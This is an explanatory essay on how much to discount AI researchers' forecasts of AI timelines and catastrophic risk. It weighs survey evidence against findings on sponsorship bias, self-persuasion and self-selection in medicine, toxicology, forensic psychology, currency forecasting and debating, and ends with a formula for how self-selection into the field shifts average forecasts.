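# How much to discount AI researchers' forecasts for employment incentives and self-selection

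## What AI researchers are asked, what they answer, and why the answers might be discounted

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) often estimate when machines will match human abilities and how likely the outcome is to be catastrophic. Policymakers and journalists cite these estimates as evidence because nobody has a well-tested model to use instead. The estimates come from surveys of people who publish in the field and from public statements by people at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of these people earn their living from the technology they are judging, and all of them chose to work on it, so readers have reason to ask how much to discount their estimates.

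AI researchers are often asked for timeline estimates and risk estimates. A timeline estimate is a person's probability distribution for when AI will reach a stated ability, or the median of that distribution. A risk estimate is a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

Forecasts of AI timelines differ widely. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute compared that remark with the views of its own expert panel, whose average member gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030 that would match some of the lab leaders' predictions. In a 2023 survey, published AI researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2047. Some forecasters outside the labs are closer to Amodei. *Handoff at Frontier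 AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project whose title puts the "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of progress driven by AI itself, in 2027.

Risk estimates vary even more. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that leading researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% and sometimes far more. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In 2022, a group of forecasters with proven records put it at 0.38%. Anyone who must act on a single number has to combine these estimates, and a simple average would treat the lab researcher, the professor and the forecaster as equally reliable and equally free of bias.

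### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is the usual baseline for such comparisons. The research group AI Impacts ran it in 2016, 2022 and 2023 with nearly identical questions. For the 2023 round, it wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 (about 15%) answered that October. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method says the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. It also says most questions went to a random fraction of respondents, so the team could ask more questions and test several wordings of the same question.

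The main timeline question concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts told respondents to consider whether such machines would be feasible, regardless of whether anyone would adopt them. It also told them to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Each of the 1,714 people who received the question gave three pairs of a year and a probability. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The averaged curve gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In the 2022 survey, the 50% date was 2060.

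These dates are less certain than they look. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement, so the headline year depends partly on the analysts' choices. The wording of the question affects it more. Half the respondents gave the number of years until there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI had arrived, and the other half gave the probability that it would arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The first format produced a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years (around 2040), and the second within 34 years (around 2057).

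A separate group of 774 people answered about the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2116, 69 years later than the date for machines doing every task, though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap. They suggest a framing effect, and note that this group had first considered several particular occupations and was not told to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Gaps like this matter when correcting a survey date for respondents' incentives, because a bias of three or four years from pay would be smaller than the difference between two ways of asking the same question.

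Nearly every respondent divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst category had a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. Each person also answered one of three more direct questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5% for the version about any such outcome from future AI advances, 10% for the version about only outcomes that come about because humans cannot control advanced AI, and 5% for the version about only the next hundred years.

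The 10% came from the version about loss of control, which is odd, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could lead to extinction and can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that many respondents chose a round number that felt about right, and that the difference between 5% and 10% means little. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich and others objected to the questions themselves, arguing that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. Randomly varying the wording does not address this objection, because every version mentioned extinction.

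The 2023 figures are now a historical baseline. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and has said the results are coming soon, but no figures from that round or any later one have appeared. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction, still treated the 2023 round as the latest large expert survey. Researchers also still use the survey's wording. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a team asked several hundred AI models ESPAI's general question on extinction, word for word, in November 2026.

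Newer surveys of researchers mostly concern attitudes, and the two discussed here give no date that could replace 2047. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 researchers to find out whether a public debate dominated by "a few powerful voices" reflects the field. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In ESPAI 2023, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Opinion may have moved since then, but these two surveys asked different people different questions.

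### LEAP and the XPT

Two other exercises survey AI experts alongside skilled forecasters. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, collects forecasts every month from the same people. At its launch it had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. It also includes 60 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions, and about 1,400 members of the American public. Participants give numerical forecasts, with written reasons, for outcomes such as the share of US working hours in 2030 that generative AI will assist (the experts' median was 18%). The institute can score these forecasts once the outcomes are known, which nobody can yet do with a forecast for 2047. Only 20 of the 339 experts worked at one of five leading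 AI companies, so the LEAP experts' forecasts mostly reflect the views of people outside those companies.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had experts and superforecasters give probabilities for several kinds of catastrophe and then debate them, to see whether argument would bring them together. For human extinction caused by AI before 2100, Grace and colleagues cite medians of 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among the AI experts. The groups were small, and the 95% interval around the AI experts' median runs from about 0.5% to 10%. The XPT question was also narrower than ESPAI's, which included permanent disempowerment and in most versions had no end date. Part of the gap between the XPT experts' 3% and ESPAI's 5% may therefore come from the questions rather than from who answered them.

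### Four ways an answer can be distorted

Even if the questions match, a researcher's answer may differ from that of an equally well-informed person with no stake in the matter. The researcher may not say what they believe, their belief may itself be biased, or people with certain views may be more likely to be among those asked.

People may say what serves their interests while believing something else. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote in a public post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible, but that he had heard the same people voice fear. Coxon is a single witness with a case to make, but if he is right, the labs' public risk estimates are too low. By contrast, a chief executive who needs to raise money has a motive to overstate how soon advanced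 AI will arrive, because an early date makes the company look more valuable.

Researchers may also come to believe what benefits them financially. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning: a person sincerely reaches a conclusion that he or she has a reason to want. For example, an engineer whose savings are mostly shares in her employer might see a new model do well on one test and badly on another, and sincerely find the good result more informative. An anonymous questionnaire protects against executives who shade their public remarks, but not against this bias, because the engineer already reports what she thinks. A related term, sponsorship bias, covers any tendency of findings or judgements to favour whoever pays for them, whether or not the person making them is sincere.

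Self-selection, where people enter or leave a group partly because of what they already believe, could give lab staff early timeline estimates even if their salaries had never changed anyone's mind. Several frontier labs openly aim to build AI with general human-level abilities, and a graduate who thinks this impossible before 2100 has little reason to apply to them. It is harder to guess which way self-selection shifts risk estimates. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone might join a lab's safety team to prevent it, refuse to work there on principle, or join and then leave, as Coxon did.

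The last distortion arises when researchers who have opened the invitation decide whether to respond. AI Impacts reports that a handful of people wrote in to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited, and that a few others avoided the survey because of their opinions. If the people who answer hold different opinions from those who don't, the survey has non-response bias and can misrepresent the profession even if every answer is honest and unaffected by pay.

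The four problems call for different remedies. Anonymity helps only with the executive. Paying respondents and sending reminders can reduce non-response, but cannot bring in people who never entered the field. None of the four problems is unique to the labs. A professor may depend on grants or on a reputation for scepticism, and a forecaster may have taken up AI questions because they seemed urgent. Asked whether its survey is biased to please funders, AI Impacts replies that money for such work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone.

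### Shift and weight

Discounting a forecast can mean shifting it, giving it less weight, or both. A shift moves the estimate in a known direction to undo an expected bias, while the weight sets how much the estimate counts beside others. A clock that is always ten minutes fast needs only a shift to be as good as any other, but one that wanders unpredictably needs a lower weight because no shift will correct it.

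Correcting a forecast for bias and changing its weight can affect the average differently. Suppose lab staff forecast 2030 and professors forecast 2046, so the plain average is 2038. A reader who thinks incentives make the lab date four years too early moves it to 2034, which changes the average to 2040. Another reader distrusts the lab staff but doesn't know which way they lean, so she keeps their date and gives it a quarter of the weight, which produces 2042. A third agrees with the four-year correction but thinks lab staff know far more than professors about the state of the technology, so he gives the corrected date three quarters of the weight. His result is 2037, a year earlier than the unadjusted average.

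A biased source can still be the best informed. People inside a frontier lab work with models before the public sees them. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. Outsiders can check that only in part, because they can't see the companies' internal work. The signatories may be wrong, or may have absorbed their employers' view of themselves, but dismissing their testimony because they have a stake would also discard what they know.

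Shifting a forecast to correct for bias also requires knowing the direction of the bias. Coxon's account and the fundraising motive show that this direction can differ between forecasts of dates and forecasts of risks, and between public and private statements. When the direction is unknown, readers can only adjust how much weight they give the forecast.

### What a median hides

Most of the figures so far are medians or averages, which hide how much respondents disagree. The median risk estimate in the 2023 ESPAI was 5%, but 42% of respondents gave the worst outcomes less than a 5% chance and 38% gave them at least 10%. Similarly, the timeline curve's 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 could come from everyone thinking that date unlikely, or from a tenth of respondents being certain of it and the rest ruling it out. Grace and colleagues plot individual forecasts, which vary widely, and warn that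 the narrower confidence interval in 2023 came from having more respondents and does not mean that opinions had converged.

Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. An employer's interests therefore do not fully determine what its staff believe. Those interests could still bias the whole group, because a bias that everyone shares shifts the group's average view without changing how much its members disagree.

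A small biased minority can hardly move the median. If one respondent in ten worked at a frontier lab and all of them gave higher risk estimates than every other respondent, removing them would lower the median only to what had been the 45th percentile. For the same reason, a survey-wide median of 5% doesn't reveal whether such a minority exists or in which direction it is biased, and finding out requires separate figures for lab staff and everyone else.

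## How pay and sponsorship shift expert judgement in other fields

Researchers in medicine, toxicology, forensic psychology and economics have compared the judgements of people who have a stake in an answer with those of people who don't. In some studies people had chosen their own employers, so the job may have changed their opinions or their opinions may have led them to the job. In others an experimenter assigned the stake, so people's opinions could not have determined who had it. The effects are large enough to matter when reading a forecast, and they often persist even when people have good reason to answer honestly.

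### Drug and device trials

Medicine has the most evidence. Most reports of clinical trials declare who paid for them (*Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*), so anyone can sort trials by funder and compare the outcomes. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review published by Cochrane, pooled 75 papers that had made this comparison, covering more than 8,000 trials of drugs and medical devices.

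Company-funded trials were 1.27 times as likely as other trials to find the company's product effective. If half of the other trials favoured a product, about 64% of the company-funded ones would. The written conclusions of company-funded trials were 1.34 times as likely to favour the product, or about 67% on the same assumption.

Some of the difference arises in how researchers interpret their results. Conclusions matched results less often in company-funded studies (risk ratio 0.83, 95% interval 0.70 to 0.98), though only six papers had data on this. *Financial conflicts of interests and results, conclusions, and quality of systematic reviews* reports a similar pattern among reviewers, who summarise trials that others have run. Two studies gave no evidence that reviewers with financial conflicts of interest obtained different results, but seven studies showed that they drew favourable conclusions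 about twice as often (risk ratio 1.98, 95% interval 1.26 to 3.11). An AI researcher's forecast resembles a conclusion more than a result, because it is one person's interpretation of evidence that other people can often read too.

Lundh and colleagues concluded that standard checks for bias, such as whether chance decided who got the drug and whether patients knew what they were taking, do not explain the difference in results between company-funded trials and others. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* gives a small example from reviews of how artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews funded by the sweetener industry had a high risk of bias, but so did 20 of the 23 reviews that had other funding or disclosed none. Three of the four industry reviews favoured sweeteners, compared with one of the other 23. With only four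 industry reviews, the ratio between these rates is very uncertain (its interval runs from about 2 to 127), but quality scores alone would not have revealed the difference.

A well-run trial can still favour whoever paid for it, because the sponsor often chooses the question. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the ways Lundh and colleagues thought sponsors could influence results, from framing the question and designing the study to reporting selectively and putting a "spin" on the conclusions. A company might test its drug against a placebo when doctors want to know whether it beats the drug they already prescribe, or against too low a dose of a rival drug.

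The choice of comparator matters even when a trial compares two drugs rather than a drug and a placebo. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 such trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. A drug did much better when it was under test than when it was the comparator. The conclusions favoured the test drug in 49% of trials and the comparator in 15%, and found the two about equal in the rest. About half of the trials disclosed industry funding, so these figures don't isolate the sponsor's influence, and newer drugs may sometimes be better.

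Some of the difference between the results of company-funded and independent trials may come from which drugs companies choose to test, rather than from bias. A company that has spent years on a drug knows a good deal about it and may pay for a large trial only when the drug looks likely to work. Its trials would then succeed more often. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of the 303 trials with only industry money and in 80.1% of the 106 with mixed funding. This gap could also have either cause. Companies may choose questions more likely to favour their treatments when they have sole control, but outside funders may also prefer to join trials of more doubtful treatments.

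### Toxicologists in industry, universities and government

Surveys of toxicologists are a closer comparison to surveys of AI researchers than trials are, because respondents answer questions rather than design a trial. Toxicologists have similar training and belong to the same professional society, but some work for companies that make chemicals and others for universities or government agencies. Three surveys asked them about the dangers of chemicals and compared their answers by employer.

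Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic published the first in 1992. In *Intuitive Toxicology*, a shorter account of the same study, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic write that they spent almost a year developing and testing the questions. The respondents were 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. The researchers mainly wanted to compare experts with the public, but they also found that toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than their colleagues in universities and government did.

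Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated much of the survey in Canada in 1993, and 150 of the national society's 490 members answered (*Intuitive Toxicology II*). In 1994 they wrote to all 857 members of the British society, and 312 replied (*Evaluating Chemical Risks*, 1996). All three surveys included a statement that if a study produces evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals, "we can be reasonably sure" that it will cause cancer in humans. The table gives the share of each group that agreed.

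| Survey | Industry | University | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (published 1992) | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Canada (1993) | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Britain (1994) | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |

University toxicologists agreed more often than industry toxicologists, by 27 percentage points in the United States, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. The Canadian groups were small (37 to 60 people each), so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain, but the direction was the same in all three countries. The two later surveys suggest that the American gap was unusually wide.

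The Canadian and British surveys also included a statement that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, without specifying the reaction. In Canada, agreement barely differed by employer, at 68% of industry staff, 72% of academics and 68% of government staff. When the statement specified that the animals got cancer, agreement fell by 26 points in industry and by 12 or 13 points in the other two groups. Canadian industry toxicologists therefore trusted animal tests about as much as the others did, except when the result counted against a chemical. British industry toxicologists were more likely than academics to agree with the general statement (52% against 37%) but less likely to agree with the one about cancer (30% against 39%).

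Motivated reasoning would produce this pattern, because people tend to apply a stricter standard to evidence they would rather not accept. But toxicologists also have a legitimate technical reason to doubt a positive result. Cancer tests often expose animals to very high doses, and 85.5% of all the British toxicologists agreed that such tests overestimate human risk because some effects occur only at those doses. Industry toxicologists, who test products for a living, may recognise false positives better than academics do. British government toxicologists, who had no product to sell, also became more sceptical once the test found cancer, by 15 points compared with 22 for those in industry.

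The groups also differed in sex and experience. Sex can't explain much of the gap. Women made up 38% of the British academics and 23% of the industry staff, and they were more likely than men to rate 27 of the survey's 29 hazards as moderate or high risks. But even if women were 20 points more likely than men to call a hazard serious, a 15-point difference in the share of women would put the two groups only 3 points apart. Differences in experience are harder to rule out. Academics did more research and less risk assessment, while industry staff did more toxicological testing. In both papers, Slovic and colleagues conclude that the employer effect exists but that they cannot separate its causes.

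The list of hazards also suggests that pay doesn't fully explain the difference between academics and industry staff. British academics were over 15 points more likely than industry staff to see a moderate or high risk in prescription drugs and in chemical pollution at work, which a commercial interest might explain. But the gap was also over 15 points for alcoholic drinks, suntanning and nuclear reactors, and few chemical companies have much commercial interest in suntanning. Toxicologists who worry more about risk in general may be less inclined to take a job in industry, which would be self-selection.

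In *Judgments of Chemical Risks*, Mertz, Slovic and Purchase (1998) gave a similar survey to 19 senior managers of a large British chemical company. The managers saw even less risk than members of the British Toxicology Society as a whole. Their views resembled those of toxicologists in industry and government, and differed from those of academics. That makes it harder to say which group was biased. A reader who treats academics as neutral will conclude that industry plays down risk, but one who treats government scientists as neutral might conclude that academics exaggerate it. The surveys can't settle this because they measured opinions about risk without comparing them with actual harm.

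Organisations can also have a stake in a high estimate. In STATS's *Toxicologists' Opinions on Chemical Risk* (2009), 937 members of the US society rated how accurately various organisations portray chemical risk. Among those who gave an opinion, 57% thought the chemical industry's association understated the risk, and 60% said the same of the drug industry's association. But 96% thought Greenpeace overstated it, and at least 79% said so of several other campaign groups. The survey did not separate the answers by employer, so industry toxicologists' leanings may have affected these ratings. Even so, the ratings suggest that a cause can influence people's estimates as well as a salary can, and that an industry's critics are not necessarily neutral.

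### Experts who think one side has hired them

Court cases leave the same uncertainty about cause and effect as the toxicology surveys, since lawyers can look for experts who already favour their side. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, the psychologists Daniel Murrie and Marcus Boccaccini and their colleagues avoided this problem by assigning experts to sides themselves. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and deceived some into believing they were working for the defence and others for the prosecution. Each expert then scored the offenders on two widely used instruments for assessing how dangerous a person is.

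Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give the same offenders higher risk scores than experts who believed they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which would put the average prosecution expert above about 80% of the defence experts if scores follow a bell curve. The typical difference was smaller, and not every expert showed the effect. But these were experienced professionals using structured instruments, and the opposing lawyers had no chance to select them for their views. Murrie said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that the team was surprised at how easily it found the effect.

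The experts did not recognise the problem in themselves. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, Murrie and Boccaccini later sent participants their scores so they could compare themselves with the others. When asked who was most vulnerable to this bias, participants typically named people unlike themselves. Another forensic psychologist, Randy Otto, told the magazine that colleagues "truly believe" their opinions do not depend on who hired them. A lab's employees may therefore be sincere when they say their employer has not influenced their forecasts, but their assurances are weak evidence.

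### Exporters and importers forecasting the yen

Ito (1988), in *Foreign Exchange Rate Expectations*, measured how a stake in the outcome affects numerical forecasts. The data came from a telephone survey that a Japanese research centre ran twice a month from May 1985, asking currency experts at 44 companies to forecast the yen's value against the dollar one, three and six months ahead. The companies included nine exporters and five importers. A weaker yen helps Japanese exporters by making their goods cheaper abroad or raising their profit per sale, while a stronger yen reduces importers' costs.

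Over 51 surveys, exporters consistently forecast a weaker yen than the average company did. Importers forecast a stronger one, though the difference was statistically clear only for one-month forecasts. Trading companies, which did somewhat more importing than exporting, leaned towards a stronger yen at all three horizons. The published version, Ito (1990), calls these "wishful expectations". The table compares the gap between exporters and importers with how far the whole group's forecasts fell short of what happened.

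| Forecast horizon | Average forecast of the yen's rise | Actual rise | Gap between exporters and importers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.4% | 2.1% | 1.2 points |
| Three months | 1.4% | 6.0% | 1.4 points |
| Six months | 0.0% | 12.0% | 2.3 points |

For one-month forecasts, the gap between exporters and importers was larger than the average company's error. For six-month forecasts, the gap doubled, but the average error grew to about 12 points, roughly five times the gap. Almost everyone failed to predict the yen's long rise, whatever they wanted to happen. If AI forecasts behave the same way, correcting for interests would remove a small part of the error in a long-range forecast date, and the rest would come from mistakes that lab staff and outsiders share.

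The same episode shows how a biased forecaster can look skilled. On average, the importers expected the yen to rise 1.9% in one month, close to the actual 2.1%, while the exporters expected only 0.8%. Had the yen fallen, the exporters would have looked more skilled, so accuracy over a single period when events moved in one direction can't show whether a forecaster had knowledge or a lucky bias.

Ito doubts that the companies were lying. An exporter might forecast a weak yen in the hope that the published average would persuade others to sell yen, but one answer among 44 would barely move the average, and traders would ignore the survey if they suspected manipulation. One explanation he suggests instead is that companies set an internal exchange rate to encourage their sales departments, and that this rate influenced their answers. He also thinks the forecasters may have been naive, and mixed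 what they hoped for with what they expected.

### Misreporting and self-persuasion

Ito's puzzle applies to any forecaster with a stake in the forecast. People misreport when they say something other than what they believe. In self-persuasion, people who need to argue for a position first come to believe it, then report that belief accurately. This is motivated reasoning in which the motive is the need to convince others.

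Anonymity removes the reason to misreport but can't correct a sincerely held belief. A gap between public and private answers therefore suggests misreporting, but the answers can match and still be biased.

Economists separate lying from sincere bias by paying for accuracy. If a person loses money when her stated belief turns out to be wrong, any slant that remains is probably sincere. *Persuasion and self-persuasion* (2020), a post by two economists who work on the question, describes an experiment in which people took an intellectual test and then bet on how well they had done. Those who learned that they could earn money by persuading others became more confident of their own performance. The experimenters also manipulated people's confidence and found that greater confidence made them more persuasive, which may explain why people convince themselves before trying to convince others.

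Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, summarise earlier experiments of this kind. In one, by Chen and Gesche, financial advisers who received a commission for recommending a particular asset were 17 percentage points more likely than advisers without a commission to choose it for themselves. Advisers who chose the asset themselves had probably come to believe in it, rather than recommending it cynically for the commission.

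A 1995 experiment by Babcock and colleagues suggests that knowing which side you are on changes how you read the evidence. Its 94 participants took opposite sides in a fictitious lawsuit. They all read the same material, then said what settlement would be fair and what a judge would award, with money at stake for accuracy. Some learned their side before reading, others only afterwards. Opponents who knew beforehand disagreed more, by about one standard deviation on both questions. Because everyone had the same facts, the extra disagreement must have come from reading them with a side in mind. In a later replication the effects were about half as large, at 0.65 and 0.39 standard deviations.

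AI researchers who formed a view on timelines before joining a frontier lab resemble the participants who read before taking a side. Once employed, they read each new result after taking one. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't show how much this effect builds up over several years.

Laboratory participants are often students with little at stake, so Schwardmann and colleagues looked for self-persuasion in a setting where people argue in earnest. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The organisers announce a motion, randomly assign teams to argue for or against it, and give them 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debate began, the researchers asked each debater how likely certain factual statements were to be true. For a motion regretting free movement within the European Union, one statement was about how many British people in a 2018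 survey thought Europe's border-free area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Debaters had the best chance of winning a prize if they gave their true estimate.

Before the motion was announced, the two sides' beliefs were the same. After 15 minutes' preparation they were 7 percentage points apart, with each side more inclined to believe the facts that helped its case. The debaters also estimated whether the side proposing the motion would win most of the *other* debates on it, so that confidence in their own speaking would not affect the answer. The gap on this question was 6 points, and both gaps were about a quarter of a standard deviation. A third measure, how the debaters divided money between charities, showed no clear effect before the debate.

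A side assigned at random a quarter of an hour earlier affected the debaters' factual beliefs more than their own politics did. Whether their politics matched the motion shifted those beliefs by less than 5 points. However, most of the debaters had fairly similar politics, and the effect of the assigned side varied greatly between motions.

Averaged over all three measures, the effect was about a fifth as large as in the laboratory studies. As reasons for the difference, Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that journals prefer striking results and that laboratory researchers may pick cases that leave more room for bias. The one standard deviation found in the original lawsuit experiment is therefore a poor guide to effects outside the laboratory, and a quarter of a standard deviation is a more cautious starting point.

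### Paying for accuracy, experience and disclosure

A larger reward for accuracy should reduce self-persuasion if carelessness causes it. At two of the competitions, Schwardmann and colleagues offered a prize of 5 euros for some questions and 50 euros for others. The larger prize made no visible difference to the gap in factual beliefs. The gap in confidence was smaller with the larger prize, at about 5 points instead of 9, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. When the prize was 50 euros, the bias cost the average debater about 2 euros in expected winnings, so people might give up such a belief if holding it cost them far more.

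Debaters with more than the median years of debating experience showed less than half the usual gap in factual beliefs (4 points instead of 10), but just as large a gap in confidence about which side had the stronger case. A forecast of when AI will match human abilities is closer to a judgement about which side has the stronger case, because it depends on an overall weighing of arguments and few of the relevant facts can be looked up.

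Hearing the other side's case for an hour didn't close the gap either. After the debate, the two sides' factual beliefs were 5 points apart and their confidence 8 points apart, even though debaters could name 25% more arguments for the opposing side than before. Most of the effect on factual beliefs remained the next day. The researchers found that debaters had partly persuaded themselves by preparing arguments for their own side and then failing to allow for how one-sided that search had been. Someone who spends every working day trying to make a technology succeed could make the same mistake without any financial motive.

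Knowing about the bias is not enough to remove it. The competitions' judges, themselves experienced debaters, predicted a 10-point gap in factual beliefs at the events where the actual gap was 8, so the debating community evidently understands that people come to believe their own side.

Disclosing an interest does more to help readers allow for bias than to correct the expert's judgement. Many of the studies in the medical review had declared their funding, and company-funded ones still favoured the sponsor. Disclosures can also be too vague to use. Of the 95 statin trials that disclosed industry money, only 20 reported what the sponsor did. Similarly, readers who learn that a forecaster works at a frontier lab know that they may need to discount the forecast, but not by how much or in which direction.

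### What carries over to AI forecasts

Evidence from medicine, courts and currency markets gives reason to expect that employment affects what AI researchers conclude. In those fields, expertise only partly protected against bias, which appeared mostly where the evidence left room for judgement. Estimates of AI timelines and risk leave a great deal of room for judgement because, unlike toxicologists, who can consult completed animal studies, AI researchers have no completed study of machines that can do every human job.

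The sizes of these effects are harder to apply to AI forecasts. A risk ratio for drug trials or a gap in belief about European opinion polls doesn't convert into a number of years or a probability of extinction. A difference of a quarter of a standard deviation is also small compared with ordinary disagreement. If beliefs follow a bell curve and one group's average is that much higher, a random member of that group will have a higher belief than a random member of the other only about 57% of the time. Knowing where a researcher works therefore tells you little about that researcher's error, though a shift of that size in every member would still move the group's median.

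The experiments with debaters, litigants and forensic experts also measured the gap between two opposed sides. At the online debating competitions, the judges' own factual beliefs lay between those of the teams, so each side accounted for only part of the 8-point gap. Lab staff have no exact opposite and should be compared with someone neutral, so treating the full gap between opponents as their bias would correct too much. But the debaters had held their positions for only 15 minutes and had nothing to gain from them the following week. Years of employment, friendships at work and shares in the company might produce a larger effect, and these studies don't show how large it could be.

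Most of these experts had an interest in one clear direction, which is their greatest difference from AI researchers. Drug companies want their drugs to work, exporters want a weaker yen and prosecutors want the offender to look dangerous. The comparison with toxicologists would most directly suggest that AI lab staff play down the dangers of what they make. But an AI company might gain from calling its product powerful enough to be dangerous, while a chemical company gains nothing from doing so.

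Paying people for accuracy reveals sincere bias in an experiment, but it is also of little use for the forecasts that matter most. An experimenter can settle a bet about an opinion poll the same afternoon, but nobody can pay a researcher this year for being right about 2047, which makes self-persuasion on such questions much harder to detect.

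## Who becomes an AI researcher and who leaves

The debaters and forensic experts were randomly assigned to sides, so any difference between the sides arose afterwards. AI researchers choose their field and usually their employer, partly because of what they already expect from AI. A group that forms this way can hold unusual views even if everyone in it reasons well, answers honestly and has never changed their mind.

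### How entry alone moves an average

Suppose a large group of students read the same evidence about AI but form different estimates of when human-level AI will arrive. Their estimates follow a bell curve centred on 2060 with a standard deviation of 20 years, so about two thirds fall between 2040 and 2080. Everyone who expects human-level AI before 2050 goes into AI research, and everyone else chooses another career. The researchers make up about 31% of the group, and their estimates average 2037. A survey of these new researchers would give an average date 23 years earlier than a survey of all the students, even though both groups have the same information.

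Few people choose a career because of a single belief. A more general formula allows for a weaker link between belief and entry:

shift = ρ × σ × λ

The shift is how many years earlier the entrants' average estimate is than the whole group's. ρ is the correlation between expecting AI early and being inclined to enter the field, σ is the standard deviation of the estimates, and λ depends only on the share of the group that enters.

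The formula follows from ranking the students by their overall inclination to enter, which combines their beliefs about AI with talent, money and everything else. The highest-ranked students enter, and their average inclination is λ standard deviations above the whole group's. λ equals the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off divided by the share of students above the cut-off. On average, a student whose inclination is one standard deviation higher expects AI ρσ years earlier, so the entrants expect it ρσλ years earlier than the whole group does. In the example above, beliefs about AI alone decided who entered, so ρ was 1 and the shift was 1 × 20 × 1.14, or 23 years.

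Economists face the same problem when they estimate what people could earn, because they see wages only for those who chose to work. In *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error*, Heckman (1977) developed a correction that uses the same λ.

The table keeps the 2060 average and the 20-year spread but makes belief a minor influence on who enters.

| Share who enter | λ | Shift if ρ = 0.1 | Shift if ρ = 0.3 | Entrants' average if ρ = 0.3 |
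|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 2 years | 5 years | 2055 |
| 31% | 1.14 | 2 years | 7 years | 2053 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 4 years | 11 years | 2049 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 5 years | 16 years | 2044 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 7 years | 20 years | 2040 |

A correlation of 0.3 means that beliefs about timelines account for only about 9% of the variation in people's inclination to enter. That still shifts entrants' average timeline by 7 years when 31% of people enter and by 16 years when 1% do. Small, sought-after groups can therefore have unusual average timelines even if their members hardly thought about timelines when they applied.

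The people who stay out must have an average forecast later than 2060, since the two groups together average 2060. If 1% enter, the average forecast of the other 99% is only about two months later than 2060, so nearly all the distortion is among the entrants. If 31% enter, the average for the rest is about three years later.

Self-selection also barely reduces disagreement. With a correlation of 0.3 and 31% entering, the entrants' estimates have a standard deviation of about 19 years, compared with 20 for the whole group. The wide disagreement among AI researchers about timelines is therefore consistent with self-selection having moved their average by several years.

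Whether the shift is an error depends on why the students disagreed. It is entirely error if the early estimates came from a hopeful temperament. But if they came from a better grasp of the evidence, the researchers' average is more accurate than everyone else's, and discounting it would make it worse. The discount should therefore remove only the part of the shift that comes from temperament.

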